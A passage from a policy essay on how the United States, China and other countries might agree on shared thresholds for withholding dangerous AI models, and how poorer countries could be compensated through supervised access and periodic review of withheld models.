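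Washington already has a group of partners with which it could set a shared limit on dangerous models. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks. They could also agree to bar their companies from publishing models above a shared threshold.

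China is unlikely to join that way. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. Beijing might instead propose the same threshold to members of its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Two groups could apply the same technical standard without either joining the other, provided that neither added commercial conditions to it.

### Countries without a frontier model

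Mao's objection could apply equally to a deal between Washington and Beijing. Xiao argues that security rules make a few companies gatekeepers and leave poorer countries dependent on them, because building their own systems takes so much time and money. She is writing about American policy, but a Kenyan or Bangladeshi official could make the same argument about an agreement that let two powers keep the best models for themselves.

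By July, Anthropic's defensive programme had reached organisations in only 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Most of the world's hospitals and power companies use much the same software but had no access to the model that was finding the software's flaws.

Restraint also protects these countries. Many have weak network defences and would suffer badly if criminals could download a better hacking tool. But their governments may reasonably accept the protection and still ask for something in return, as non-nuclear states did in the 1960s. The two powers could offer them supervised access to withheld models for defending their networks, and published versions with the dangerous abilities removed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose identity checks that would let virologists with a legitimate need use abilities withheld from others. Such a scheme could admit researchers from any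 country.

The scope of the limit would matter as much as the compensation. A poor country would lose very little from a ban on models that can guide someone in making a pandemic pathogen. It could lose much more from a limit on hacking ability, because that ability is closely tied to ordinary programming. A threshold based on a model's size or ranking could shut it out of the best systems. Governments could reduce these losses by reviewing each withheld model at fixed intervals and allowing its release once its added risk had become small. That might take a year or two of software repairs for a hacking model, but it may never happen for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.
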